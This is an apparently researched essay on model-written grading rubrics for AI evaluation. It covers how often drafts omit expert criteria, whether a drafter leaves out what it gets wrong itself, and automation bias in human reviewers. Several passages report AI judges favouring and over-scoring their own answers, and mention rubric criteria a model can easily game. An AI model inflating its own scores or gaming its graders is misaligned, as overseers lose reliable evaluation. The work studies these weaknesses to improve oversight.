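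In one of Dhole and Agichtein's examples, a woman in labour at a small rural health post that cannot perform surgery asks what to do if there are complications. The model's draft rubric covers an urgent transfer, danger signs and how to contact emergency services. The physicians' rubric includes those points and adds substantive ones that the draft lacks, including advice for the wait for transport. If the umbilical cord comes out before the baby, the woman should raise her hips and avoid pushing the cord back in. If she bleeds heavily after the birth, her uterus should be massaged. The physicians also penalise answers that recommend manoeuvres a woman in labour cannot perform on herself.

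The same draft has a more obvious fault. Five of its ten criteria describe good behaviour but carry negative points, such as −4 for "Does not downplay the urgency of complications". Under the usual scoring rule, an answer that meets these criteria loses points. The positive criteria total 17 points and the reversed ones −17, so an answer that meets all ten would score zero. This mistake seems to have been common. Across 300 conversations, physicians' own answers averaged 0.366 on the physicians' rubrics and −0.035 on the model's drafts. A reviewer would probably spot the reversed signs quickly, but fixing them would not add the missing advice on the umbilical cord.

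Besides missing criteria, Aich and colleagues list eight types of failure: subjective language, criteria that a judge lacks the evidence to check, criteria that combine several requirements, irrelevant criteria, excessive strictness, repetition, criteria that a model can easily game, and badly chosen weights. Several appear in the drafts above. For instance, the demand for particular software libraries is too strict, and Dhole and Agichtein's improved drafts contain repetition. A reviewer can find all eight by reading the criteria and their weights.

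A second model is not a reliable substitute for a human reviewer of the draft. Aich and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 480 rubrics that they had damaged and 60 that they had left intact, and asked it to name the fault, if any. It was right 56.7% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the intact rubrics as sound, so a reviewer who relied on it would face many false alarms.

### How drafts differ between models

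Combining drafts from two models could help if they leave out different things. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) compared rubrics from five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Each model wrote five to eight broad criteria, such as coherence or relevance, for a whole type of task rather than a single question.

Each model was fairly consistent when it applied its own rubric. GPT-4o scored the same answers with and without worked examples, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.89 on three of the four datasets, but at only 0.53 on the fourth, which consisted of summaries of biomedical papers.

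The team then gave rubrics by GPT-4o and Llama to the other models. For everyday dialogue, the models agreed well on most of Llama's criteria, scoring 0.73 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the biomedical summaries, agreement was below 0.2 on every criterion from either rubric, and zero on GPT-4o's criterion for the use of terminology. Models may apply the same criterion, such as "accuracy", very differently if they do not share the necessary knowledge.

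The dialogue rubrics transferred well, so Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that it is a mistake to generate a rubric once and use it with every model. The models also proposed somewhat different criteria. For dialogue, GPT-4o proposed humour, politeness and creativity, while Llama proposed fluency and understanding of context. This gives some support to KWBench's practice of combining several drafters. But these are broad qualities, and the study does not show whether models also differ in the specific facts they leave out.

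### Where model-written rubrics kept up with clinicians

The best result for model drafts comes from clinical notes. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tested Hyperscribe, Canvas Medical's software for turning recordings of appointments into updates to patients' records. Twenty clinicians wrote two rubrics for each of 823 encounters, and OpenAI's o3 wrote a third for each from the same transcript and patient history.

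The team tested seven versions of the software. Each version produced ten notes per encounter, and every rubric ranked those ten notes. The team compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

For $n$ notes, $C$ is the number of pairs that two rubrics put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ten notes make 45 pairs, so without ties a tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics put about 32 pairs in the same order and 13 in opposite orders.

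For the first four versions of the software, the two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other (median tau 0.47 to 0.57) more than with o3's (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three versions, the clinicians agreed less with each other (0.38 to 0.43), and their rankings matched o3's at least as well (0.42 to 0.46). A rubric from o3 cost about $0.02, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's.

Part of the explanation is that the notes had improved. The median score rose from 84% to about 95%, and at least a quarter of the notes scored 100%. When most notes are close to the maximum, small differences decide the ranking, and any two rubrics are likely to disagree more. Shah and colleagues argue that this cannot be the full explanation, because agreement between clinicians and o3 did not also fall. They attribute the rest to better model-written rubrics. But o3 wrote only 823 rubrics, one per encounter,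 so all seven versions appear to have been scored with the same rubrics, and only the notes would have changed.

Some agreement was also built in, because every rubric had to include one criterion on whether the note was complete and another on whether it repeated information already in the patient's record. The clinicians' rubrics had a median of only five criteria and o3's had four to six, so these two criteria could account for much of a ranking.

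The clinicians' rubrics may not have been fully independent of a model either. Clinicians could start from an empty page or from a "starter rubric" that the system had filled in from the case. Shah and colleagues do not say whether a language model wrote these starter rubrics or how many clinicians used them. If a model wrote them, some of the agreement between clinicians and o3 could be agreement between two models. The clinicians could change anything in a starter rubric, though, and their rubrics, unlike o3's, had to pass a scoring test before the team accepted them.

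Canvas Medical funded the study and employs several of its authors, but they do not claim that model-written rubrics are clinically equivalent, and they point out that two rubrics can rank notes identically while emphasising different aspects of care. The task also suits a model well, because a good note records what happened in the appointment and o3 had the transcript. The missing lithium warning, by contrast, depends on knowledge that is not in the patient's question.

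### Criteria that models can write but do not include

A model-drafted rubric may lack a criterion because the model never generated it, or because the model generated it but left it out during selection. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) separates the two cases for due-diligence tasks, in which a professional investigates a company or a deal. Its method generates a large pool of candidate criteria from the task and its supporting documents, then ranks them and keeps a limited number. On four test tasks, the pools contained on average 87.6% of the criteria that senior professionals had written.

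That is much higher than any recall in RubricBench, but the comparison is not fair because the pools are not finished rubrics, there were only four tasks, and the model had documents to search. Searching the documents in different ways added much more coverage than generating more criteria did, which fits RubricBench's finding that sampling extra rubrics hardly helped.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, also found that models can produce useful criteria in the right conditions. They showed GPT-OSS-120B pairs of answers, with the better one labeled, and asked which criteria would tell them apart. They pooled these criteria and trained a small network to choose up to six for each new task, using only the task's text. With the chosen criteria, GPT-OSS-120B judged 82.8% of RubricBench pairs correctly, compared with 83.1% using the human rubrics and 59.0% using its own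 drafts.

The method needs tens of thousands of labelled pairs. Its training data came from HelpSteer3, one of the datasets behind RubricBench, and although the team removed examples that overlapped with the tests, the remaining ones may still resemble the test examples. The bank's criteria are also general, so that they apply to many tasks. They can remind a judge to look for safety warnings, but they are unlikely to mention lithium. The bank fell furthest short of the human rubrics on safety, with 83.8% against 92.5%.

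### How far to trust the reference rubric

Recall is measured against the experts' rubric, but expert rubrics also have gaps. RubricBench's reviewers kept only essential criteria that both annotators supported. A sound criterion in a model's draft would count as a "hallucination" if only one annotator had thought of it.

RubricBench's data suggest that many model-drafted criteria were at least somewhat relevant to the task even though they had no match in the human rubrics. Between 54% and 76% of the drafted criteria had no match. Zhang and colleagues rated 732 model-written criteria for how necessary they were to the task, and 17.9% received the lowest rating, compared with 10.1% of the human criteria. The inference about relevance assumes that the rated sample was not unusually good.

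No one knows what recall a second expert would achieve, either. If two specialists wrote rubrics independently and each contained only 60% of the other's criteria, a model's 54% would look much better. RubricBench's annotators wrote independent versions, so the team could have measured this. The closest evidence comes from Shah and colleagues, who found that clinicians' rubrics agreed only moderately, even before the notes improved.

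Recall also weights every criterion equally. The lithium draft has a recall of 75%, and so would a draft that included the lithium warning but left out the advice to stay active. Weighted recall is the total weight of the reference criteria in the draft divided by the total weight of all reference criteria. It is 10/20, or 50%, for the first draft and 17/20, or 85%, for the second, which reflects the harm of each omission much better.

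Counting matches can also overstate what a draft covers. *RubricArmor* (2026) distinguishes a rubric that omits an essential criterion from one that includes a criterion too vague to catch the error. A catch-all criterion such as "mentions relevant drug interactions" could count as a match for the lithium warning, but it would catch a missing warning only if the judge already knew about the danger.

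The most serious limit is that recall cannot detect anything missing from the reference rubric. If the expert had also forgotten lithium, the three-criterion draft would have a recall of 100%.

### Whether newer models draft better rubrics

Many of the models that drafted rubrics in these studies are now old. Dhole and Agichtein used a 14-billion-parameter model, Siro and colleagues used GPT-4o and its contemporaries, and Shah and colleagues used o3. Newer models write somewhat better rubrics. In RubricBench, when models judged using rubrics they had drafted themselves, accuracy rose from 46.7% for GPT-4o-mini to 60.4% for Gemini-3-Pro.

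But the stronger models also judge better without a rubric, so their drafts add little. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in any of these comparisons. It chose the better answer in 61.1% of RubricBench's pairs without a rubric and in 60.3% with rubrics it wrote itself. On safety, its rubrics lowered its accuracy from 56.3% to 51.2%.

These are accuracy figures, and a newer model's recall could have improved more than its accuracy. The drafters in RubricBench also worked from the instruction alone, whereas projects such as XpertBench give the drafter an expert's reference answer. Drafts in those projects probably have fewer gaps than the ones in RubricBench, at least on points the expert mentioned.

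## Whether a model leaves out what it gets wrong itself

Even the best drafting method in RubricBench missed nearly half of the human criteria. If a drafter's omissions are random, they make scores noisier, but if they cluster on the points that the drafter's own answers get wrong, the rubric is most lenient where the model is weakest.

The hypothesis is that a drafter is more likely to omit a criterion that its own answer fails than one that its answer meets. If so, a model in the lithium example that leaves out the interaction when advising the patient will usually also leave it out of the rubric.

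### Why recall cannot settle the question

Testing whether a model leaves out the criteria it fails itself requires checking, for each criterion in the reference rubric, whether the model's draft includes it and whether the model's own answer to the same task meets it.

| | Drafter's answer meets it | Drafter's answer fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the draft | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Missing from the draft | 15 | 30 | 45 |
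| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Recall is 55%. The draft omits a quarter of the criteria that the answer meets and three quarters of those it fails. The odds ratio expresses the difference as one number. It divides the odds of omission among failed criteria by the odds of omission among met ones:

$$\frac{30/10}{15/45}=9$$

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that omissions are unrelated to the drafter's failures. In that case, a draft with 55% recall would cover about 33 of the 60 criteria that the answer meets and 22 of the 40 that it fails. Recall could also be 55% if the draft covered none of the 40 failed criteria, or all of them, so recall alone is not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

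Omitting criteria at random does not raise the drafter's score on average, but omitting the ones it tends to fail does. Suppose all the criteria have equal weight and the drafter's answer deserves 60%, but it meets 45 of the 55 criteria in its own draft, or 82%. If the omissions were independent of its failures, it would be expected to meet 33 of the 55, which is still 60%. Another model that also deserves 60%, but whose failures are unrelated to the gaps in this draft, would score about 60% and appear to be 22 points worse.

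Expert review helps less than one might hope. Suppose reviewers notice one in five of the omitted criteria, whatever their kind. They restore 3 of the 15 that the drafter's answer meets and 6 of the 30 that it fails. The answer fails 24 of the 36 criteria still missing, and its score falls only to 48 out of 64, or 75%. Even if the answer failed all nine restored criteria, it would also fail 21 of the 36 still missing.

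Some criteria are obscure enough that most models would overlook them both when answering and when drafting, so an odds ratio above 1 would not prove that the drafter's own gaps in knowledge caused its omissions. To test that, a team would have to check whether the drafter's omissions match its own failures better than they match other models' failures.

### Why answering and drafting might fail together

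A drafter that sees only the task has to work out what a good answer contains, which is much of the work of answering. Sun and colleagues made this step explicit when they had models draft their own rubrics. They told the model to outline internally what a strong answer needs to cover, list the most likely mistakes, and then write four to seven criteria, all without answering the question. Listing mistakes gives the model a second chance to think of something missing from its outline, such as the lithium interaction, but the model cannot list a mistake that it does not recognise as one.

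The earlier cases of the performance improvement plan in KWBench and the missing interest rate in RubricBench fit this account. But both are selected examples, so they cannot show how often a model fails on the same point when answering a task and when drafting its rubric.

### Requirements that are easier to name than to meet

A model can often state a requirement that it cannot satisfy. In *RubricCraft*, a Microsoft paper, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied spreadsheet tasks from the benchmark SpreadsheetBench v2. The median task checks 142 cells that should change and 6,374 that should not. Any competent drafter can write "no other cells change", but the same model may still alter one by accident. If there were many such criteria, the table would show a large count of criteria that the draft contains and the answer fails, which would lower the odds ratio.

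The older models that Siro and colleagues tested also seem to have been better at naming criteria than at using them. When the models were given no examples, an average of 73% of their distinct criteria for summaries of biomedical papers matched one that humans had written, compared with 61% for news summaries. (The paper's text describes the biomedical match as the weakest, but its table doesn't support this.) Yet when the models scored summaries on the humans' criteria, their scores correlated with human scores at below 0.3 for biomedical papers and around 0.5 for news. The models' success at naming criteria may not extend to more specialized ones, because naming a drug interaction takes much more medical knowledge than naming a broad quality such as coherence.

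Some omissions may also come from how a team prompts the model. Dhole and Agichtein found that giving the model even randomly chosen example rubrics noticeably improved the match between its drafts and physicians' criteria. Random examples are unlikely to contain the missing medical facts, so they probably helped by showing the model the expected format and level of detail.

To find omissions, Tkachenko and colleagues have a model write an answer meant to satisfy every criterion in the draft rubric. A separate model call then sees the question and this answer, but not the draft, and lists what a good answer would still need. In the lithium example, a model might find it easier to notice that a finished reply about ibuprofen ignores the patient's other medicine than to think of the interaction while writing a list of criteria. This can recover knowledge the model has but did not use, though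 it will not help with an interaction the model has never learned.

A reference answer might also fill gaps in a draft. Hasanbeig and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write one set of rubrics for spreadsheet tasks from only the task and the original workbook. For a second set, it also received the changes that the benchmark's reference solution makes, along with more carefully engineered instructions. The second set passed 29.5% of 312 wrong spreadsheets, compared with 42.6% for the first.

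However, the solution in this case mostly prevented wrong criteria, which reviewers can often spot anyway. Without it, 14% of the criteria contradicted the benchmark's expected values, against 2.6% with it. The solution did not help fill gaps, since the rubrics written without it were almost five times as long and covered 57% of the fixes that the benchmark requires, against 46% for those written with it.

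### The closest evidence to a direct test

No known published study compares what a model leaves out of the rubrics it drafts with what that same model gets wrong. The closest is *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026), from Johns Hopkins University and Amazon. The study used 105 HealthBench questions and the physicians' rubrics for them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra answered the questions, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 each drafted a rubric from the question alone.

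The team did not compare the wording of the criteria. They asked Terra to edit each of its answers, with as few changes as possible, until the answer met every criterion in a model's draft. They then counted how many of the physicians' criteria the edited answer met. Their measure is

$$Q=\frac{P_{\text{after}}-P_{\text{before}}}{F_{\text{before}}}$$

where $P$ is the number of physicians' criteria that the answer meets and $F$ is the number that it fails. If a draft covered everything that the answer got wrong, and Terra could correct it, $Q$ would be 1.

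$Q$ was 11% with Opus 5's drafts and not distinguishable from zero with the other two drafters'. So an answer could satisfy an entire draft and still fail nearly all of the physicians' criteria it had failed before.

The team also did the reverse, having Terra edit its answers to fail every drafted criterion. The edited answers failed 55–70% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had met. Taken at face value, the drafts covered much of what Terra already did well and almost none of what it did badly, as the hypothesis predicts.

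Part of this contrast comes from the editing. To fail every drafted criterion, Terra cut its answers to 42% of their original length on average, and an answer that short will fail many criteria whatever the draft contains. The team therefore also had Terra edit for one criterion at a time, which left the shortened answers at 92% of their original length. When Terra changed an answer to meet a drafted criterion that the answer had failed, the new answer met no additional physicians' criteria in 82–87% of cases. When Terra changed an answer to fail a drafted criterion that the answer had met, only 47–57% of the edits had no effect on the physicians' rubric.

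The most relevant version starts from the physicians' criteria, as the two-by-two table does. Terra edited its answer for a single physicians' criterion, and the team checked whether any drafted criterion also changed. A drafted criterion changed more often when the original answer had met the physicians' criterion than when it had failed it.

Some imbalance between the drafts and the physicians' rubrics would exist even if omissions were random, because deleting a passage can break several criteria at once, while adding a sentence often satisfies only one. The same imbalance appears within the physicians' own rubrics, where editing an answer to change its result on one criterion also changed its result on another for 53% of the criteria it met and 29% of those it failed.

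Terra's knowledge also limits the test, because Terra made the edits. If a draft contained "mentions relevant drug interactions" and Terra had not learned about lithium, it might add a sentence about some other drug. The edited text would still fail the physicians' criterion, which would look like a gap in the draft. That result is fair for a team that wants to train Terra on the draft, but it does not separate gaps in the drafter's knowledge from gaps in Terra's.

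Most importantly, the drafters and the answering model were different in this experiment, so it cannot show that a model overlooks its own mistakes.

A direct test could use the same HealthBench questions. Each model would answer every question several times, so that a single mistake would not be taken as a gap in its knowledge. It would draft a rubric in a separate session. A judge from another company would mark the answers against the physicians' criteria. People or another model would then decide which of those criteria each draft contains, without knowing which ones the answers failed. The team would fill in a separate two-by-two table for each question before combining the results, because hard questions alone could otherwise produce a high odds ratio.

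The team would also compare each drafter's omissions with the other models' failures. If the odds ratio between Claude's omissions and its own failures were 4, and the ratio with GPT's and Gemini's failures were 3.8, the models would share these gaps. If the second ratio were 1.2, most of the effect would be particular to Claude.

This would not need much data. With the same proportions of failed and omitted criteria as in the invented example, about 800 criteria would give an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.5. About 80 HealthBench conversations would supply that many, but the test would need more because criteria from the same conversation are not independent.

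Deciding what counts as a match would be harder. Skalnes and colleagues found that a standard score for the overlap between drafts and physicians' rubrics was around 0.5 under one definition of similarity, but as low as 0.1 when a match required one criterion to logically imply the other. A team would need to report the odds ratio under both loose and strict definitions. Newer models may also have seen HealthBench's public rubrics in training, which would make their drafts look better than they would on a new question.

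### Mistakes that models share

The results from Skalnes and colleagues suggest that drafts from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic models covered Terra's failures less well than they covered everything else. That would be unexpected if the failures were peculiar to Terra, so models from different companies probably share some of the gaps.

Hasanbeig and colleagues offer evidence from a different kind of task. Their method, RubricCraft, compares actual attempts at a task to find differences that no criterion in the rubric covers. In their invented example, two spreadsheets have the same correct totals, but one contains formulas and the other contains pasted numbers that will not update. A rubric that checks only the totals gives both the same score, but comparing the spreadsheets reveals the missing criterion.

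They tried this with a single attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also written the rubrics. The method changed 30 of 259 rubrics, but those covered no more of the benchmark's required fixes than before (35.9%, down from 39.1%, a difference that could be chance). With attempts from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, it changed 29 rubrics, and coverage on 27 of those tasks rose from 38.5% to 48.6%.

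This is consistent with a model's own attempt having the same gaps as its draft. But three attempts also contain more information than one, regardless of which models made them, and the team did not include a comparison with three attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol alone. The team also evaluated the revised rubrics on the same spreadsheets that had prompted the revisions, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

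AI agents audited 19 of the three-model version's repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. Some of the harmful ones changed the rubric to accept a mistake that all three models had made. When every attempt contains the same error, comparing them doesn't reveal it, and the agreement can look like evidence that the rubric is too strict. The paper describes the models as coming from three families, but OpenAI made two of them, so they may share more mistakes than that description suggests.

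However, models that agree are not always making a shared error. In 11 of the 19 audited cases, the auditors concluded that the benchmark's reference solution was wrong. A criterion that every model fails may therefore reveal a shared blind spot or be a bad criterion, and someone has to examine the case to find out which.

Models that work alike may also overlook each other's faults when they judge. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a paper on panels of AI judges, cites a 2025 finding that judges favour models functionally similar to themselves. That would be a reason for a project that drafts rubrics with several models to choose ones that make different mistakes. Picking models from different companies is only a rough way to do this.

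### When the drafter also marks its own answers

A criterion that makes it into the rubric can still fail to catch the drafter's mistake if the drafter is also the judge. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how often judges wrongly pass their own work. They began with instruction-following and programming tasks, because a program can check whether an answer really meets each criterion. For a judge $J$ and a model $G$ that wrote the answers, let $O(J,G)$ be the share of criteria that $G$'s answers truly fail but $J$ marks as met. The team then calculated

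$$\frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of }O(J,G)\text{ over unrelated models }G}$$

A lenient judge that wrongly passes its own failures and other models' failures at the same rate has a ratio of 1. If it wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models', the ratio is 1.5.

On the programming tasks, most of the 12 judges had ratios significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. A ratio can be this large when the judge rarely makes mistakes on other models' work, and GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall. On the instruction-following tasks, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

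Pombal and colleagues interpret this as self-preference, a tendency to favour one's own output. A mistaken belief could have the same effect, since a model that misunderstands how a function behaves may write a faulty program and then judge it correct for the same reason. The team checked whether GPT-5's ratio was high only because its mistakes were harder to detect, and found that it remained well above 1 in three of the four difficulty groups. That check does not rule out a mistaken belief that affects both the program and the verdict. If such beliefs are part of the explanation, the programming result indirectly supports the idea that a model's errors carry over from answering to evaluating.

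On HealthBench, six of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, which indicates self-preference. The other six, including both Claude models and both Llama models, showed none. GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than its general leniency would explain, and the smallest Gemma model gave itself nearly 11 more. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy. No program can check HealthBench's criteria, so the team used the majority verdict of five models as the standard. If those models share a misconception, the comparison won't reveal it.

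Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found a more consistent effect with newer models. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answered 620 questions that practising US doctors had asked, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by amounts ranging from 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

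The effect was about the same size, 1.26 positions, when the judges worked without a rubric on a sample of 100 questions. Ansari and colleagues conclude that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference. That conclusion is too broad, because their rubric consisted of five general qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, and judges could rank the answers in a different order from their scores. Pombal and colleagues found that judges favoured themselves much less when they marked separate criteria than when they chose between two answers.

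Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review, so it is unclear whether the models or their outside judges were closer to the truth. The effect persisted when judges weren't told who wrote each answer, and was slightly smaller when they were. This suggests that judges respond to something in the answer itself, perhaps its style or which points it includes.

Neither study had the models draft the rubrics, but the two effects would add up if one model drafted the rubric and judged answers with it. In the invented example, the answer deserves 60% but scores 75% on the reviewed draft, failing 16 of its 64 criteria. If the drafter is also the judge and wrongly passes a quarter of those 16, the score rises to 52 out of 64, or 81%. An impartial outside judge would remove those 6 percentage points but not the other 15, which come from criteria missing from the rubric.

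## How people review a machine's suggestions

The invented example assumed that reviewers notice one in five of the criteria missing from a draft. The true figure depends on how people behave when a machine has already done part of their work. Psychologists who studied this in simulated cockpits found that people often stop checking for themselves.

### Commission errors and omission errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, distinguishes two errors that result. A commission error happens when someone follows a machine's wrong advice without verifying it, or despite evidence against it. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the machine did not detect it.

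A doctor who approves "advises two weeks of strict bed rest" because the model wrote it has made a commission error. A doctor who overlooks the lithium interaction because the draft does not raise it has made an omission error. (An omission is the gap in the rubric; an omission error is the reviewer's failure to notice it.)

Omission errors matter more than commission errors in rubric review, partly because there are fewer chances to correct them later. If a rubric wrongly demands bed rest, good answers will lose points, and somebody may look into why. If it leaves out a lithium warning, answers without the warning lose no points, so nothing in the scores prompts anyone to investigate.

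### How anchoring differs

Anchoring, the pull of a first suggestion on later judgement, can occur without a machine. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) cites a courtroom study in which information that judges received at the outset influenced the sentences they passed.

Someone with automation bias does not check a suggestion properly, while an anchored person may check it carefully but starts from it. Suppose a draft gives the lithium warning a weight of 3, and a doctor would have chosen 10 without seeing the draft. If the doctor thinks it over and raises the weight to 6, that is anchoring. If the doctor leaves it at 3 because they assume the model got the weights right, that is automation bias.

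When the warning is missing altogether, the two causes are hard to tell apart. The doctor may keep thinking about back pain because the draft is about back pain, or may assume that the model has already considered drug interactions, and the rubric is the same either way. The experiments below mostly measure what people did, so they cannot always show which cause was responsible.

### Students in a simulated cockpit

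In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. According to Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students each completed eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, or the aircraft passed a marker on the map, they had to press the correct button.

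Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed, on average, 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted them, and only one student followed none.

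The aid still helped overall. The table shows the average number of correct responses, and its middle row is the last row minus the first.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The abstract of the 1999 paper states that people without the aid outperformed people with it, but the figures in the NASA report support this only for the 12 events on which the aid failed.

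The same figures give a rough idea of how reliable an aid has to be. Having the aid raised the chance of a correct response by about 0.127 on each event it handled correctly and lowered it by about 0.516 on each event it got wrong. If the aid fails on a share $d$ of events, the average gain per event is

$$0.127(1-d)-0.516\,d$$

which reaches zero when $d$ is about 0.20. With an aid that failed on more than one event in five, the students would have done better alone, provided they relied on it just as much. The drafts in RubricBench missed human criteria far more often than that. The comparison is loose, because an expert who writes a rubric alone also forgets things, and people may rely less on an aid that fails often. But it shows that a draft can be mostly right and still leave the reviewer worse off.

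On average, the students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so a belief that it was perfect does not explain why they missed events. Those who believed that the aid made them more accurate, or that it took over responsibility for the task, made more errors of both kinds.

Omission errors were less common than commission errors in this experiment, but that may not hold for rubric review. An unannounced event still showed on the screen, where a gauge stayed in its red zone for up to ten seconds. A doctor reviewing the lithium rubric has no similar signal that something is missing.

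### Attempts to prevent the errors

Skitka then tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. Half the students saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid. In training, some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions, others learned that they must, and another group learned about both kinds of error and how to avoid them.

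None of these measures significantly affected omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Training people about the two errors reduced commission errors to 2.59, from 3.84 with the ordinary training. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report in their published paper on crews that training reduced only commission errors, and that teams were as likely as individuals to miss what the aid had missed.

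This is discouraging for projects that hope to fill gaps by adding a second reviewer or telling reviewers to be careful. But the two students in each pair were not independent checks. Both could see the aid's announcements, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. An expert who receives a draft that a colleague has already approved is in a similar position, unlike one who lists the important points before seeing any draft.

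Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making some pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may also tend to feel accountable.

The pilots were also likely to "remember" cues that had not been there, if a pilot would expect to see them. A reviewer might make the same mistake and report in good faith that they had checked a rubric for drug interactions when they had not. A signed statement that nothing is missing is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer checked for omissions.

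Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" for errors like these because it encourages organisations to respond with training and new procedures, which do not address all the causes. Their examples include omission errors made in health care with systems that alert users to possible problems. In rubric review, more scepticism towards the model would not help a doctor who has never heard of the interaction.

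### Missing branches in a list of faults

A fault tree is a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when branches are missing, using a tree of reasons a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the design and gives the main results.

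The full tree had six branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. It also had a category for all other problems. Some students received this tree, and others received one with three of the six branches removed. The instructions warned that the branches probably did not cover everything. Each student estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each category.

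Students with the full tree attributed 39.0% of failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to other problems. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed about 46.8% to other problems, but they attributed only 14.0% and assigned the rest to the branches they were shown.

One way to express how much of the gap people noticed is

$$\frac{o_p-o_f}{e-o_f}$$

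where $o_p$ is the share that readers of the pruned tree gave to other problems, $o_f$ is the share that readers of the full tree gave to them, and $e$ is the share that would have accounted for the missing branches. The result is 0 if readers did not adjust at all and 100% if they adjusted fully.

| Readers | Branches removed | Given to "other" | Should have been | Share of the gap noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
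| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. That seems too harsh, because the mechanics noticed about 41% of the gap, two and a half times as much as the students did on the same pruned tree. The 41% is a rough figure, since it compares a group of 13 mechanics with a group of 16. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later paper on the same effect, supports the milder reading. It found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

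People may miss the gap because they cannot think of the missing causes, are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations and found that the first was the main one. If the same is true of rubrics, warning doctors that a model wrote the draft would not help much, because it would not help them think of the lithium interaction.

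In another experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people who saw a pruned tree also judged the car less likely to fail at all. A rubric that omits a danger could likewise make a patient's question look safer than it is, and a doctor who thinks the question is routine may not search hard for what else could go wrong.

Of the older experiments, the fault tree experiment is the closest to approving a draft rubric. In both cases, a person receives someone else's organised list, in which every entry is sensible but important entries are missing. The readers of the fault tree had the easier task, because they only had to sense that something was missing and estimate how much, while a doctor has to say what it is. But nobody asked the students or mechanics to repair the tree, so a doctor explicitly told to look for gaps might find more of them.

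### Suggestions from language models

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 410 people hired online and registered their hypotheses in advance. The participants read quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston and chose the themes that applied to each. They could choose from 20 themes for the New York quotes, which concerned COVID-19 and vaccination.

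Some participants worked without help. Others saw suggested themes from OpenAI's GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 3.1, as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as options already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. The table shows the results for the New York quotes and GPT-4's suggestions.

| | No suggestions | With suggestions |
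|---|---|---|
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| Suggested themes that at least three people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Suggested themes that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The suggestions saved no time, contrary to the team's hypothesis. Some of the extra time may have gone to answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were, which only the assisted participants were asked. The assisted participants were more confident in their work than the unassisted group, but did no better or worse on questions testing their understanding of the task. Knowing that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how helpful they found them.

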